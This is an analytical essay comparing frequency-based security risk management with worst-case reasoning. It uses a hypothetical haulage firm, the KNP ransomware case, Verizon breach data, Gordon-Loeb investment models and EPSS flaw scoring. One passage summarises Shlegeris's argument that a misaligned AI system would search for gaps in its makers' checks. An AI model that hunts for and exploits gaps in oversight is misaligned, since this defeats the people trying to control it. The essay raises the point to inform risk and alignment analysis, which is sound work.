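# Breach frequency statistics and worst-case reasoning about catastrophic risk

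## Two ways of judging a security risk

Security risk assessment means deciding which threats deserve money and attention, and how much. Most people who run computer security for a company or a public body rely largely on frequency-weighted management, in which they look at how often each kind of attack happens and what it costs, then give priority to the frequent, costly kinds. Others use worst-case reasoning, in which they identify the worst outcome they cannot exclude and base the judgement or design on that outcome rather than the typical one. Cryptographers routinely reason this way, and so do many of those who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe nobody would get a second chance to prevent.

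Often the two methods recommend the same thing. They come apart when the common losses are small and the large loss has never happened.

### One firm, two rankings

An imaginary haulage firm has revenue of $20 million a year. About three times a year, somebody steals an employee's password and uses it to divert a payment or read a mailbox, and each theft costs the firm $40,000. That sum is realistic, since Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study*, based on cyber-insurance claims, puts the median loss for small and medium-sized businesses at about $38,000. In ten years, intruders have never locked every file the firm needs to operate, including its backups. Such an attack would destroy the business, costing its owners $10 million.

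A manager who ranks risks by frequency times cost calculates an annual cost of $120,000 for password thefts and zero for the destructive attack, because its observed frequency is zero. She buys two-step login for the whole staff. A manager who ranks risks by the most harm a successful attack could do compares $10 million for the destructive attack with $40,000 for a password theft, and buys backups that no intruder can reach from the firm's network.

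Zero is a poor estimate. If the counting manager replaces it with a guess, the two threats have equal expected losses when the yearly chance of destruction is 1.2%, because 1.2% of $10 million is $120,000. Above that figure, her own method ranks destruction as the larger risk. She can't tell from the firm's history whether the chance is above or below 1.2%, because a firm that faced exactly that chance every year would still get through ten years without being destroyed about 89 times in 100. So the two managers disagree partly over method and partly over the yearly chance of destruction, which neither of them knows.

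The example separates small thefts from ruinous attacks too neatly, because both can begin in the same way. KNP, a real haulage company in Northamptonshire, was 158 years old and running 500 lorries in 2023 when a ransomware gang called Akira got into its systems, apparently by guessing one employee's password. According to the BBC's *Weak password allowed hackers to sink a 158-year-old company*, KNP said that it had insurance against cyber-attack and that its IT met industry standards. A specialist negotiating firm estimated that the ransom could be as much as £5 million, which KNP did not have. The company lost all its data and closed, and 700 people lost their jobs. A manager who treats small thefts and ruinous attacks as separate risks will undervalue two-step login, which reduces small thefts and also blocks one way a ruinous attack can begin.

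### The terms

An *incident* is any event that compromises security. A *breach* is an incident in which investigators have confirmed that someone gained unauthorized access to data or systems. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the latest edition of a yearly study, uses a slightly narrower definition and counts only confirmed disclosure of data. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is therefore usually an incident but not a breach.

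A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a defined population over a defined period. The haulage firm's rate of three thefts a year is an example. Percentages in breach reports are easy to misread as base rates. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but that figure covers only organisations that had already suffered a breach. As the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix to the report, it does not mean that any given organisation has a 48% chance of being hit.

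The firm has to use a base rate from other organisations to estimate the chance of something that has never happened to it. The *reference class* is the set of past cases similar enough to supply that rate. It could be other hauliers, other firms of the same size, or all British businesses, which suffered an estimated 19,000 ransomware attacks in one year, according to the government survey that the BBC cites. Each choice gives a different estimate. Martin-Vegue advises starting with organisations of the same industry, size and region, then adjusting up or down for the firm's own history and for what hired testers find when they try to break in.

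*Expected loss* is the probability of each outcome times its cost, summed over the outcomes:

E[L] = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Security courses teach a shorter version, in which risk equals likelihood times impact. A manager who enters only a typical impact leaves out the unusual ones. If the haulage firm has a 0.5% chance of being destroyed each year, its expected loss is $120,000 from thefts plus $50,000 from its possible destruction, which does not appear in its books.

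An *irreversible loss* is one after which nobody can restore the earlier state or correct the mistake on a later attempt. Irreversibility is a separate property from size. Among American companies with revenue above $250 million, the costliest 2.5% of claims in Verizon's insurance data each exceeded $22 million, yet losses at that extreme came to no more than 2% of revenue. Those companies could pay, repair the fault and carry on, whereas KNP could not, even though its bill was much smaller.

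The remaining terms describe attackers. An *opportunistic attacker* takes whichever target is easiest and moves on when one resists. A *determined attacker* wants one particular target and keeps searching until he finds a way in or runs out of resources. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the BBC that ransomware gangs keep "finding organisations on a bad day", which fits the opportunistic type.

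Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains the difference in terms of the attacker's costs. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, from attacks that take fresh effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach vastly more people, so anyone who attacks victims individually has to find unusually valuable ones. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) makes a similar division between "commodified" and "tailored" attacks. It adds that the vast majority of attacks are commodified, and that researchers have studied tailored attacks less, partly because they are rare.

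Defence works differently against each kind of attacker. In one of the formal models in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019), an attacker gives up on a system once the most damage he could still do there is less than he could do elsewhere. To deter him, a firm only needs to be a less attractive target than the alternatives. Against a determined attacker, it has to worry about its *weakest link*, the least protected part of the system, which decides the outcome when the attacker can find it and needs only one way in. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a tutorial on secure computing, notes that the defender has to cope with every exploitable fault, including those nobody has discovered, while the attacker needs only one.

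### Three things called worst-case reasoning

People use "worst-case reasoning" to mean a belief about attackers, a rule for making decisions, or a way of choosing what to work on. Each has different arguments for and against it.

The belief is that *an attacker will find the flaw*. Suppose the haulage firm has 200 logins, ten of them with guessable passwords. An intruder who tries one login at random has a 5% chance of picking a weak one. If the manager fixes nine of the ten, that chance drops to 0.5%. But an intruder who can try every login will get in as long as one weak password remains, so partial repair achieves nothing against him.

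*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, centers on this and related distinctions. A misaligned AI system, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, would search for gaps in their checks, so he thinks that closing only some of the gaps gains little. The training process that produces such systems is not searching for a harmful one, so the risk at that stage depends on how common harmful systems are among those that training might produce, not on whether one is possible. Shlegeris says he had confused the two cases until shortly before he wrote the piece. His distinction implies that the existence of a rare flaw is decisive only if someone capable is looking for it.

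Attackers often leave a weakness alone. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) accepts, for high-assurance settings, the assumption that someone will exploit any weakness, but calls it entirely inappropriate for the financial crime aimed at two billion internet users, because those criminals have to make a profit. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. Knowing the name would open the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

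The rule is to *take the option whose worst outcome is least bad*, which decision theorists call maximin. Suppose the haulage firm can afford either two-step login or protected backups, at the same price. Two-step login stops the thefts, but the worst outcome is still the loss of a $10 million business. With backups the thefts continue, and the worst outcome is those thefts plus a rebuild costing, say, $1 million. Under maximin, the firm chooses the backups whether the yearly chance of a destructive attack is one in fifty or one in fifty million, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Backups have the lower expected loss only if that chance is above about 1.3%, assuming two-step login does nothing to reduce it, which the KNP case makes doubtful.

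Ignoring probability is easier to defend when an opponent picks the outcome than when it happens by accident, as when a disk fails. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models a defender who chooses how much to spend, knowing that a rational attacker will respond. This is a max-min problem. The defender's optimal spending is generally well above the figure from the older Gordon-Loeb model, in which only the defender makes decisions. But the attacker also faces costs and a limited budget, so he is far from the all-powerful enemy that a bare maximin rule assumes.

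In his essay *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), the security writer Bruce Schneier criticizes a cruder relative of maximin, in which people imagine the worst possible result of an action and then behave as though it were certain. He objects that this covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis and can support any position or its opposite. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant, the power might run out and society collapse. This is a decisive objection to reasoning that considers only one side. Someone applying maximin properly would compare the worst outcome of building the plant with the worst outcome of not building it, which is not one-sided but gives little help when both outcomes are dreadful.

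The last sense is *working on bad scenarios on purpose*. Our haulage firm might spend a weekend rehearsing the loss of every server even if nobody thinks it likely. Shlegeris explains why cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message: a method that survives that assumption also works in milder conditions, but the reverse does not hold.

His second reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of success P follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of the progress made minus the difficulty of the problem. The curve's slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at a 1% or 99% chance of success, so the same effort raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds as at either extreme. On this reasoning, someone who thinks success likely should work on scenarios worse than he expects, and someone who thinks failure likely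 should work on better ones, so a person who focuses on surprisingly dire scenarios is probably an optimist.

The three senses lead to different replies when a critic calls a scenario far-fetched. Someone who expects an attacker to find the flaw has to reply that the event would be very unlikely as an accident, but an attacker is trying to cause it. Someone who has chosen to work on bad scenarios can agree and carry on. A follower of maximin can also agree, but then needs a further reason for letting an improbable event decide everything.

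### The disputed inference

Breach statistics invite an argument about catastrophe that runs as follows:

1. Most recorded breaches use familiar methods, and the victims survive them.
2. The future will resemble the record.
3. So extreme attacks deserve little weight, including in thinking about AI.

*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, a 2020 commentary by James Lewis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes a similar argument without discussing AI. Lewis writes that people have predicted a catastrophic cyberattack since the mid-1990s, but that none has happened, if a catastrophe must involve large-scale casualties and destruction. He concludes that the idea is a doubtful basis for policy. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) uses a different reference class, the blackouts that follow hurricanes, to question the fear that a hostile state could black out a country and throw it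 into chaos.

Step 1 has good support within its scope. Even among small firms, only the costliest 2.5% of insured losses in Verizon's claims data exceeded 7% of revenue. Verizon's breach report found that criminals who used AI to write malicious software mostly reproduced known techniques, though its incidents end in October 2025 and it notes early signs of change since then. There are two ways to test this step. The first is to ask what gets into breach data, since an attack is counted only if it succeeds and somebody notices it. The second is to ask whether a few enormous losses outweigh all the ordinary ones, in which case "most breaches" is the wrong basis for judging the risk.

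The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is much easier to doubt. Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report “Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe”* (2020), a reply in a trade publication, calls it imprudent to infer from peacetime what attackers would do in a war. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Criminals after money tend to leave the shared core of a financial system alone because it is well defended and attacking it invites retaliation. A state that wants disruption may hardly care about either. The history of mostly criminal attacks is then uninformative about an attack on the core "for incentive reasons rather than small-sample ones", and another twenty years of the same data would not help. This argument rests on a model rather than measurements, and the paper allows that strong enough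 defences can deter many attackers. Still, it shows that step 2 depends on an assumption about who attacks and why. Ways to test that assumption directly include examining how attackers choose their targets, asking how much a stretch of years without a catastrophe can prove, and checking whether recorded incidents involving AI are holding steady in frequency and severity.

Step 3 does not follow even if the first two steps are true. It also needs the premise that an outcome's severity does not make up for its rarity, and the haulage firm's 1.2% chance of ruin is a counterexample to that premise. The step raises the further questions of whether expected loss handles such cases well and whether an irreversible loss calls for some other rule. Methods that combine frequencies with worst cases are also relevant, since they let a manager use both kinds of evidence. Extending the argument to AI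 needs a separate defence, because the extension holds only if advanced AI systems belong in the same reference class as the thieves and spies of the breach record. People who judge AI by its worst outcomes deny that they do.

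## What breach statistics record

Breach statistics count the security failures that somebody noticed, described and shared. The claim that most breaches use familiar methods rests largely on collections of these cases, the best known of which is Verizon's. The reliability of the claim depends on how cases get into the collection.

### How a case gets in

Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report draws on cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic investigators, police forces and cyber-insurers, as well as Verizon's own investigations and incidents that have become public. It doesn't survey businesses at large. Analysts translate each case into a shared vocabulary called VERIS, which has fields for who acted, what they did, what they did it to and what harm followed. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and contains 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625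 were breaches.

Verizon counts an event only if someone has confirmed that an organisation's data or systems were exposed, altered or made unavailable. The record must also include at least one type of action and normally have seven of 34 fields filled in, though Verizon relaxes the field requirement for confirmed breaches and denial-of-service attacks.

Because a breach must be confirmed, a lost laptop may count as a breach or only as an incident, depending on what its owner can prove. In the 2025 edition of Verizon's report, 82% of incidents involving lost or stolen equipment counted as breaches. In the 2026 edition the figure is 17%, and Verizon suggests that owners often couldn't establish whether anyone had read the data.

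Verizon leaves unknown values out of its calculations, so each percentage has its own denominator. The victim's size is unknown in 15,006 of the 22,625 breaches, about two-thirds. A firm that follows Martin-Vegue's advice to start with organisations of its own size can therefore use only the remaining third.

### What the headline figures measure

In the 2026 data, 31% of breaches began when an attacker exploited a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. The share was 20% a year earlier. The share that began with abuse of credentials, such as stolen passwords, fell from 22% to 13%. Verizon calculated the 2026 percentages from about 20,000 breaches, excluding those that arose from employees' mistakes or misuse of their access.

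Three points of the nine-point fall in credential abuse come from a change in categories. Verizon now tracks pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to persuade someone to help, as a separate way into a system. Some pretexting cases also involve stolen credentials, and under the previous year's categories the new figure would have been 16% instead of 13%. The 13% also counts only breaches that began with credential abuse. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of cases, so the lower figure is not a reason to postpone two-step login.

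The figures on repairs come from a different source, scans of computers at more than 13,000 organisations. The scans look for flaws that attackers are known to have used, as catalogued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems, down from 38%. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations also had more flaws to fix, with a median of 16, up from 11. Because the scans include organisations that were not breached, they are a better guide to the condition of ordinary firms than the breach percentages are.

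Verizon does not report what share of breaches involved zero-days, which are flaws that attackers used before the software's makers knew about them. It does report that attackers used 29% of the catalogued flaws before their public disclosure that year, but this can't be converted into a share of breaches without knowing how many victims each flaw produced. An extortion gang used one zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of business programs, to break into more than 100 organisations, while another zero-day might be used against a single target. The catalogue also leaves out any flaw that nobody has caught an attacker using, so it may miss those used by careful spies.

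Old flaws remain useful to attackers. Attackers targeted nearly half of the catalogued flaws with detectable activity almost every day, and four-fifths of that group had entered the public register before 2024.

Espionage was a motive in 13% of breaches overall, but the share varied widely by industry: 2% in healthcare, 3% in finance, 33% in public administration and 71% among utilities. A power company that used the 13% average to estimate its own share would be using the wrong reference class. The share also varied by region, with 3% in North America and 36% in Asia and the Pacific, although Verizon attributes some of the high Asia-Pacific figure to the mix of organisations that send it cases there.

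### Why a share is not a chance

To get from a share of breaches to the chance of suffering one, a manager has to multiply:

chance of a ransomware breach this year = chance of any breach this year × share of breaches involving ransomware

In Verizon's data, 48% of recorded breaches involved ransomware. If the haulage firm's breaches would resemble the recorded ones, a 2% yearly chance of any breach means about a 1% chance of a ransomware breach, and a 20% chance means nearly 10%. The 48% figure does not indicate whether the firm's yearly chance of any breach is closer to 2% or 20%.

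A survey of randomly chosen firms could supply the missing number, because its organisers know how many firms they asked. Verizon has no such total, because nobody knows how many organisations would have appeared in its data if they had suffered a breach.

The share of breaches that begin with software flaws can also rise when the number of such breaches does not. Suppose a country has 200 breaches in a year and 40 of them, or 20%, begin with software flaws. The next year staff get better at spotting fraudulent emails and phone calls, and the other 160 breaches fall to 89. Flaws still account for 40 breaches, but their share is now 31%. These are the same two percentages that Verizon reported. Verizon's total rose, so its increase has a different explanation, but the percentages alone are consistent with either one.

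### Why the count nearly doubled

Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), a trade magazine's account of the previous edition, gives 12,195 breaches among 22,052 incidents. Recorded breaches therefore rose by 86% in a year and incidents by 44%. These increases alone do not show that the world became nearly twice as dangerous.

Verizon points to changes in how it collects data. It added contributors and got better at collecting cases in bulk from public extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and ransomware gang activity. It doesn't say how many of the extra 10,430 breaches came from these changes and how many from a real increase in attacks, so nobody can work out the true rise from the published totals.

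Incidents that were not breaches fell from 9,857 to 9,236, so breaches account for all of the increase in incidents. That is roughly what one would expect if much of the growth came from bulk collection, since extortion and espionage campaigns tend to involve stolen data. It isn't proof, because attackers may really have turned towards theft, and the change in how many lost laptops counted as breaches pushes the figures in the other direction.

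Uneven geographic coverage also complicates the comparison. According to Computer Weekly, the researchers acknowledge that their data lean towards North America and have been trying to improve coverage elsewhere. Each new contributor in Europe or Africa raises the number of recorded breaches, even if no more breaches are happening.

New contributors can even change the figures for past years. When Verizon added data from firms that negotiate ransoms and trace payments, its median ransoms for 2023 and 2024 differed from the ones it had already published. But the median still fell from 2023 to 2024 in the larger sample, and fell again in 2025. A trend that holds after a big change in who supplies the data deserves more confidence than a one-year jump in a total.

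### What never reaches the data

Verizon gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points for its breach figures. This margin covers only random sampling error. If every contributor misses the same kind of intrusion, adding more cases will shrink the margin without making the estimate more accurate.

Breach statistics omit intrusions that victims haven't noticed. Verizon says there are many of these but can't say how many. Its review of the year mentions a China-linked group that kept access to a network for four years, and no annual count can include an intrusion like that until somebody finds it. Ransomware gangs, by contrast, have to reveal themselves to get paid. Crimes that are easy to notice are therefore likely to be overrepresented, and Verizon accepts that this may be true of ransomware.

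Victims who do notice a breach may not report it, and how many stay silent depends partly on the law. Insiders, mostly people making mistakes, were involved in 44% of public-administration breaches but only 12% of breaches overall. Verizon points out that governments often have to report more kinds of incident, in more detail, than private firms do, and that few contributors supply its government cases, so the difference may not mean that officials are more careless. Australia has required larger businesses to report ransom payments since May 2025, but victims who refuse to pay don't have to report under that scheme, so its figures will also be incomplete.

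Some errors inflate the count. Ransomware gangs advertise their victims, and they sometimes recycle old breaches or invent new ones to look more successful. Verizon compared these claims with payments into the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets and found that, for the median gang, about 9% of advertised victims had paid. In its separate data on ransomware cases, 31% of victims paid. Invented victims would help explain the gap, but so would victims who pay quickly and never appear on a gang's list.

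Failed attacks are missing from breach statistics almost by definition. Verizon has data from email filters covering some 3.7 billion messages, but it analyses that data separately from breaches. Breach reports can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to set budgets. An attack may be rare in the record because hardly anyone tries it, or because a defence that everyone already has is stopping it. In the second case, a manager who cancels the defence because the attack is rare may expose her organisation to it.

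Secret state operations are even harder to count, and Verizon says that classified breaches are less likely to reach its data. Its 2026 report does include an account by Singapore's cybersecurity chief of a campaign against the country's telecommunications companies. The companies detected the intruders themselves and told the government, which assigned more than 100 specialists to the response and later chose to speak about it publicly, as another government might not have done. But Verizon now also collects public espionage campaigns in bulk, which should raise the espionage share. The 13% could be too low or too high, and I can't see how to tell which from the report itself.

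Even recorded cases have to fit existing categories, which limits the finding, mentioned earlier, that criminals who use AI mostly reproduce known techniques. The AI company Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users against whom it had taken action for malicious cyber activity, and classified their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example in existing malicious software. Verizon notes that this measures rarity only within the catalogue. A wholly new technique would have no entry, and a user Anthropic failed to catch would not be among the 793. The data are therefore good evidence that the users who were caught mostly used AI for known techniques, but much weaker evidence about anyone else.

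### A method behind 1% of breaches

Suppose that investigators record 1,000 breaches, 20 by determined attackers and 980 by opportunistic ones. Ten of the breaches involve a difficult method, such as finding and exploiting a new flaw in the victim's own software. The method's 1% share of all breaches can mislead, because determined attackers may have used it in as many as half of theirs.

| Attacker | Used the method | Did not use it | Total |
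|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Determined | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Opportunistic | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A manager who looks only at the bottom row sees a method behind 1% of breaches and puts it near the end of her list. But determined attackers used it in 8 of their 20 breaches, or 40%. Opportunistic attackers used it about 0.2% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, also lets an investigator reason backwards from the method to the attacker:

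P(determined | method) = P(method | determined) × P(determined) / P(method) = 0.40 × 0.02 / 0.01 = 0.80

An investigator who finds this method should think it 80% likely that the attacker was determined, even though determined attackers cause only 2% of recorded breaches.

Suppose also that investigators record only a fifth of the breaches in which a determined attacker uses the difficult method, but half of other breaches. The eight recorded cases then stand for 40 real ones, and the other 992 for 1,984. The method's true share of all breaches is about 2.2%, still small enough to ignore on a ranked list. Among determined attackers, its share rises from 40% to about 63%. In this example, the missing cases matter less than the question the manager asks, because even a complete count would mislead her if she wanted to know about determined attackers and looked up the average for all attackers.

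The right figure for an organisation depends on who is likely to break into it. If determined attackers were behind 71% of its breaches, the method would appear in about 28% of them, at the rates recorded in the table. I chose 71% because it is the espionage share among utilities, but spies only roughly match determined attackers, since some of them go after easy targets in bulk. The 28% is a share of breaches and doesn't measure how likely the organisation is to suffer one.

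### What the data do establish

A count of detected breaches is most useful as a minimum. In roughly 6,200 of the breaches Verizon recorded, attackers got in through software flaws, which is enough to show that such attacks happen in practice and don't work only on careless firms in one industry. Undetected or unreported breaches would only add to that count, so the same data can't supply a maximum, especially for quiet intrusions.

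Breach data are also a reasonable guide to which common weaknesses to fix first. Evidence from investigators, insurers and police forces shows that attackers repeatedly get in through unpatched software, stolen credentials and deceived employees. Unrecorded breaches would have to differ greatly from recorded ones for these routes to be unimportant to ordinary criminals.

This is good news for the haulage firm, because its likely attackers are the ones the collection covers best. Among breaches of organisations known to be small, every recorded motive was financial. That uniformity is probably due partly to where the cases came from, but it fits what one would expect of a firm with little worth spying on. The statistics are less useful to a power company. Verizon has only 597 breaches of utilities, and most were motivated by espionage, the motive for which it is hardest to measure how many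 breaches go undetected or undisclosed.

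## Managing security by expected loss

Breach records show which attacks are common, but a manager with a budget also needs to know how much each defence would save. The usual starting point is *annual loss expectancy* (ALE), the expected loss from one kind of event over a year:

ALE = yearly rate of occurrence × loss per occurrence

The haulage firm's ALE is $120,000 for password thefts and, at a yearly chance of 0.5%, $50,000 for the destructive attack.

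### Comparing two defences

A defence can make an event rarer, cheaper or both. Its value for the year is:

net benefit = ALE before − ALE after − yearly cost of the defence

The teaching slides *Security Metrics, Security Investment Models and Intro to R* recommend investing only if this figure is positive. Suppose two-step login costs the firm $15,000 a year, stops four-fifths of the thefts and cuts the chance of a destructive attack from 0.5% to 0.3%. Suppose also that protected backups cost $20,000 a year and would let the firm rebuild after a destructive attack for $1 million instead of losing the business.

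| Defence | ALE, thefts | ALE, destruction | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $120,000 | $50,000 | $0 | – |
| Two-step login | $24,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $101,000 |
| Protected backups | $120,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Both | $24,000 | $3,000 | $35,000 | $108,000 |

If the firm can afford only one defence, it should buy two-step login. Adding backups raises the net benefit by just $7,000, because two-step login already prevents some of the attacks whose damage the backups would limit.

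In *Managing Security Investment Part III*, the computer scientist Tyler Moore recommends choosing whichever of two defences has the higher return on security investment, which is net benefit divided by cost. The login defence alone returns about $6.70 per dollar, and the two together return about $3.10. A manager who looked only at this ratio would buy just the login defence and forgo the $7,000 gained by adding the second, so the ratio is more useful for ranking purchases than for deciding when to stop buying.

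That $7,000 also depends on the table's 0.3% figure, which is a guess at the yearly chance of a destructive attack once the firm has two-step login. Backups pay for themselves only if that chance is above about 0.22%, which is their $20,000 cost divided by the $9 million they would save. The firm's ten years without such an attack are too short a record to tell whether the chance is 0.3% or 0.22%.

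Loss per event can also be hard to estimate. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events. After they removed events without a monetary loss or full company details, 3,792 remained.

### How much to spend

Firms can buy some defences, such as staff hours spent checking systems, in any quantity. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend when each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before.

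In their model, an attack occurs with probability t, succeeds with probability v and costs λ if it succeeds. They call v the vulnerability, a different sense of the word from a software flaw. They write L for tλ, so the expected loss with no further spending is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), which keeps falling as z rises but never reaches zero. The firm chooses z to maximise:

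net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

The answer depends on the shape of S. One class of functions that Gordon and Loeb examine is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β describe how productive the spending is. If L = $400,000, v = 0.5, α = 0.00001 and β = 1, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a successful attack. With no spending, the expected loss is $200,000. The best budget is $41,421, or 20.7% of that expected loss, and it leaves the firm $17,157 better off. A budget of $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by exactly $100,000, so the firm would gain nothing. At the best budget, an attack still has a 35% chance of succeeding, which the firm accepts because preventing more attacks would cost more than it saved.

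Their other class is S = v^(αz+1). This can be rewritten as S = ve^(−kz), with k = −α ln v, so each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. When any spending is worthwhile, the best budget is z* = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by the expected loss gives:

z*/(vL) = ln(y)/y, where y = kvL

The right-hand side is largest when y = e, where it equals 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb prove that the same limit holds for the first class whenever β is at least 1. A firm in either class should therefore never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the extra security, and it should usually spend much less.

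For the second class, the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. With the same α and L, spending pays only when v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, each dollar lowers the probability of a breach too little to be worth spending. The model holds the threat fixed, so attackers don't respond to what the firm leaves exposed, and following this advice would be dangerous against an attacker looking for the weakest link.

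In lecture slides, Loeb recommends the 37% limit for "a wide range of circumstances" and notes that mathematicians have generalised the model. But the limit doesn't always hold. In the haulage example, backups cost 40% of the expected loss from destruction and are still worth buying, because the firm can't buy a fraction of a backup system. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that such fixed costs can raise the best budget.

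Gordon and Loeb also assume that the loss stays below some very large sum, and they state that the model is not meant for national assets or other cases in which a loss could be catastrophic. They exclude these cases because the firm in the model is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about averages. Such a firm is indifferent between an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 and an even chance of gaining $40,000 or $60,000, since both average $50,000. Gordon and Loeb consider this unrealistic for an immense loss, and say that a risk-averse firm would spend more. The owners of the haulage firm could reasonably consider losing their business an immense loss, and then they could not use the 37% ceiling to decide how much to spend on backups.

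### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

A firm that repairs software needs to estimate the probability that each flaw will be attacked. The public register, CVE, lists hundreds of thousands of flaws. Many organisations rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 but doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw within the next 30 days, according to *The EPSS Model* by FIRST, the association of security response teams that publishes both EPSS and CVSS. Its statistical model is trained on past attacks to identify which features of a flaw tend to precede exploitation. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that these include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description,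 its CVSS details, online mentions and public exploit code. FIRST publishes the scores and the general method but not the underlying data or the model itself.

An EPSS score covers exploitation anywhere, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that a given firm has a 90% chance of being attacked. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all exploited flaws were never used in attacks on more than one in 5,000 organisations. EPSS also leaves out the damage an attack would do and the firm's other defences. To get from a score to an expected loss, the manager has to estimate both, as well as how likely the attacks are to reach her firm.

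The current version, EPSS 5, appeared on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security, which helps develop the system, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on a scale where random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The announcement doesn't include a comparable score for CVSS, so the clearest comparisons between EPSS and severity ratings use version 4.

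In *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, Jacobs (2025), a developer of EPSS, considers a firm that fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. The firm would fix 50.7% of all scored flaws and cover 74.6% of those that attackers used in the next 30 days, but only about 6% of its repairs would deal with a flaw in use. With EPSS 4, it could get about the same coverage by fixing 6% of flaws, and 47% of its repairs would deal with a flaw in use.

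In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder, independent test of version 4. They ranked newly published flaws 30 days after publication, took the top 5% under each system, and checked which flaws entered the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws over the following 180 days. They excluded flaws already in the catalogue.

| Flaws published | Later catalogued | In EPSS top 5% | In CVSS top 5% | In neither |
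|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the 2025 group, flaws scoring 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and publication order decided which of these tied flaws were included. Even the best possible choice among them would have caught only nine of the 40, so EPSS's advantage there doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. In the 2026 group, a different choice could have reversed the result, and 11 cases are too few to support a firm conclusion anyway.

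EPSS looks much weaker in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test than in Jacobs's, probably because they remove the known cases and wait longer for new ones, whereas Jacobs includes old flaws that attackers may have been using for years. EPSS helps a firm decide which repairs to make first, but a low score is a poor reason to treat a new flaw as safe. Scores can also change quickly. One flaw in the 2025 group scored 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days, and entered the catalogue about seven weeks later.

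### The case for counting

The best argument for frequency-weighted management is that firms can't fix everything. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the Gordon-Loeb model, starts from the fact that organisations have limited resources. Verizon's scans found that organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the catalogued flaws on their systems. Advice that any flaw might be fatal is little help to a manager who can't repair all the flaws that attackers are already using. She can use expected loss to decide which repairs to leave for later.

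Managing security by expected loss also works well against opportunistic attackers, the kind most firms face. These attackers tend to move on when an easy method stops working, so the savings from two-step login are likely to last. Some of those savings would disappear against a determined attacker.

Verizon's insurance claims suggest that most losses are also survivable, so a firm that sets its priorities badly can usually correct them. When events are common, the firm can quickly learn whether it needs to. If two-step login did nothing and thefts continued independently at an average of three a year, there would be only a 5% chance of a year with no thefts. One year without thefts would therefore be fairly good evidence that the login works. For an attack with a 0.5% chance each year, equally strong evidence would take 600 years without an attack. EPSS's developers get feedback much faster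 than in either case, since they collect evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws every month.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Cormac Herley argues that the alternative to counting has a logical defect. His example, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), is the claim that someone will guess a six-character bank password. A successful guess would confirm the claim, but no amount of safe use can prove it wrong, because it has no deadline and the person making it can always reply that the guess hasn't happened yet.

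No observation can refute a claim that a precaution is *necessary*. That would take a system that lacks the precaution and is secure, and nobody can observe that a system will never fail. One successful attack does refute a claim that a precaution is *sufficient*. Herley concludes that new attacks can add precautions to the list, but no observation can remove one or show which matter most. He mentions that he has used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for 15 years without incident, but by his own argument this doesn't show that the password is secure.

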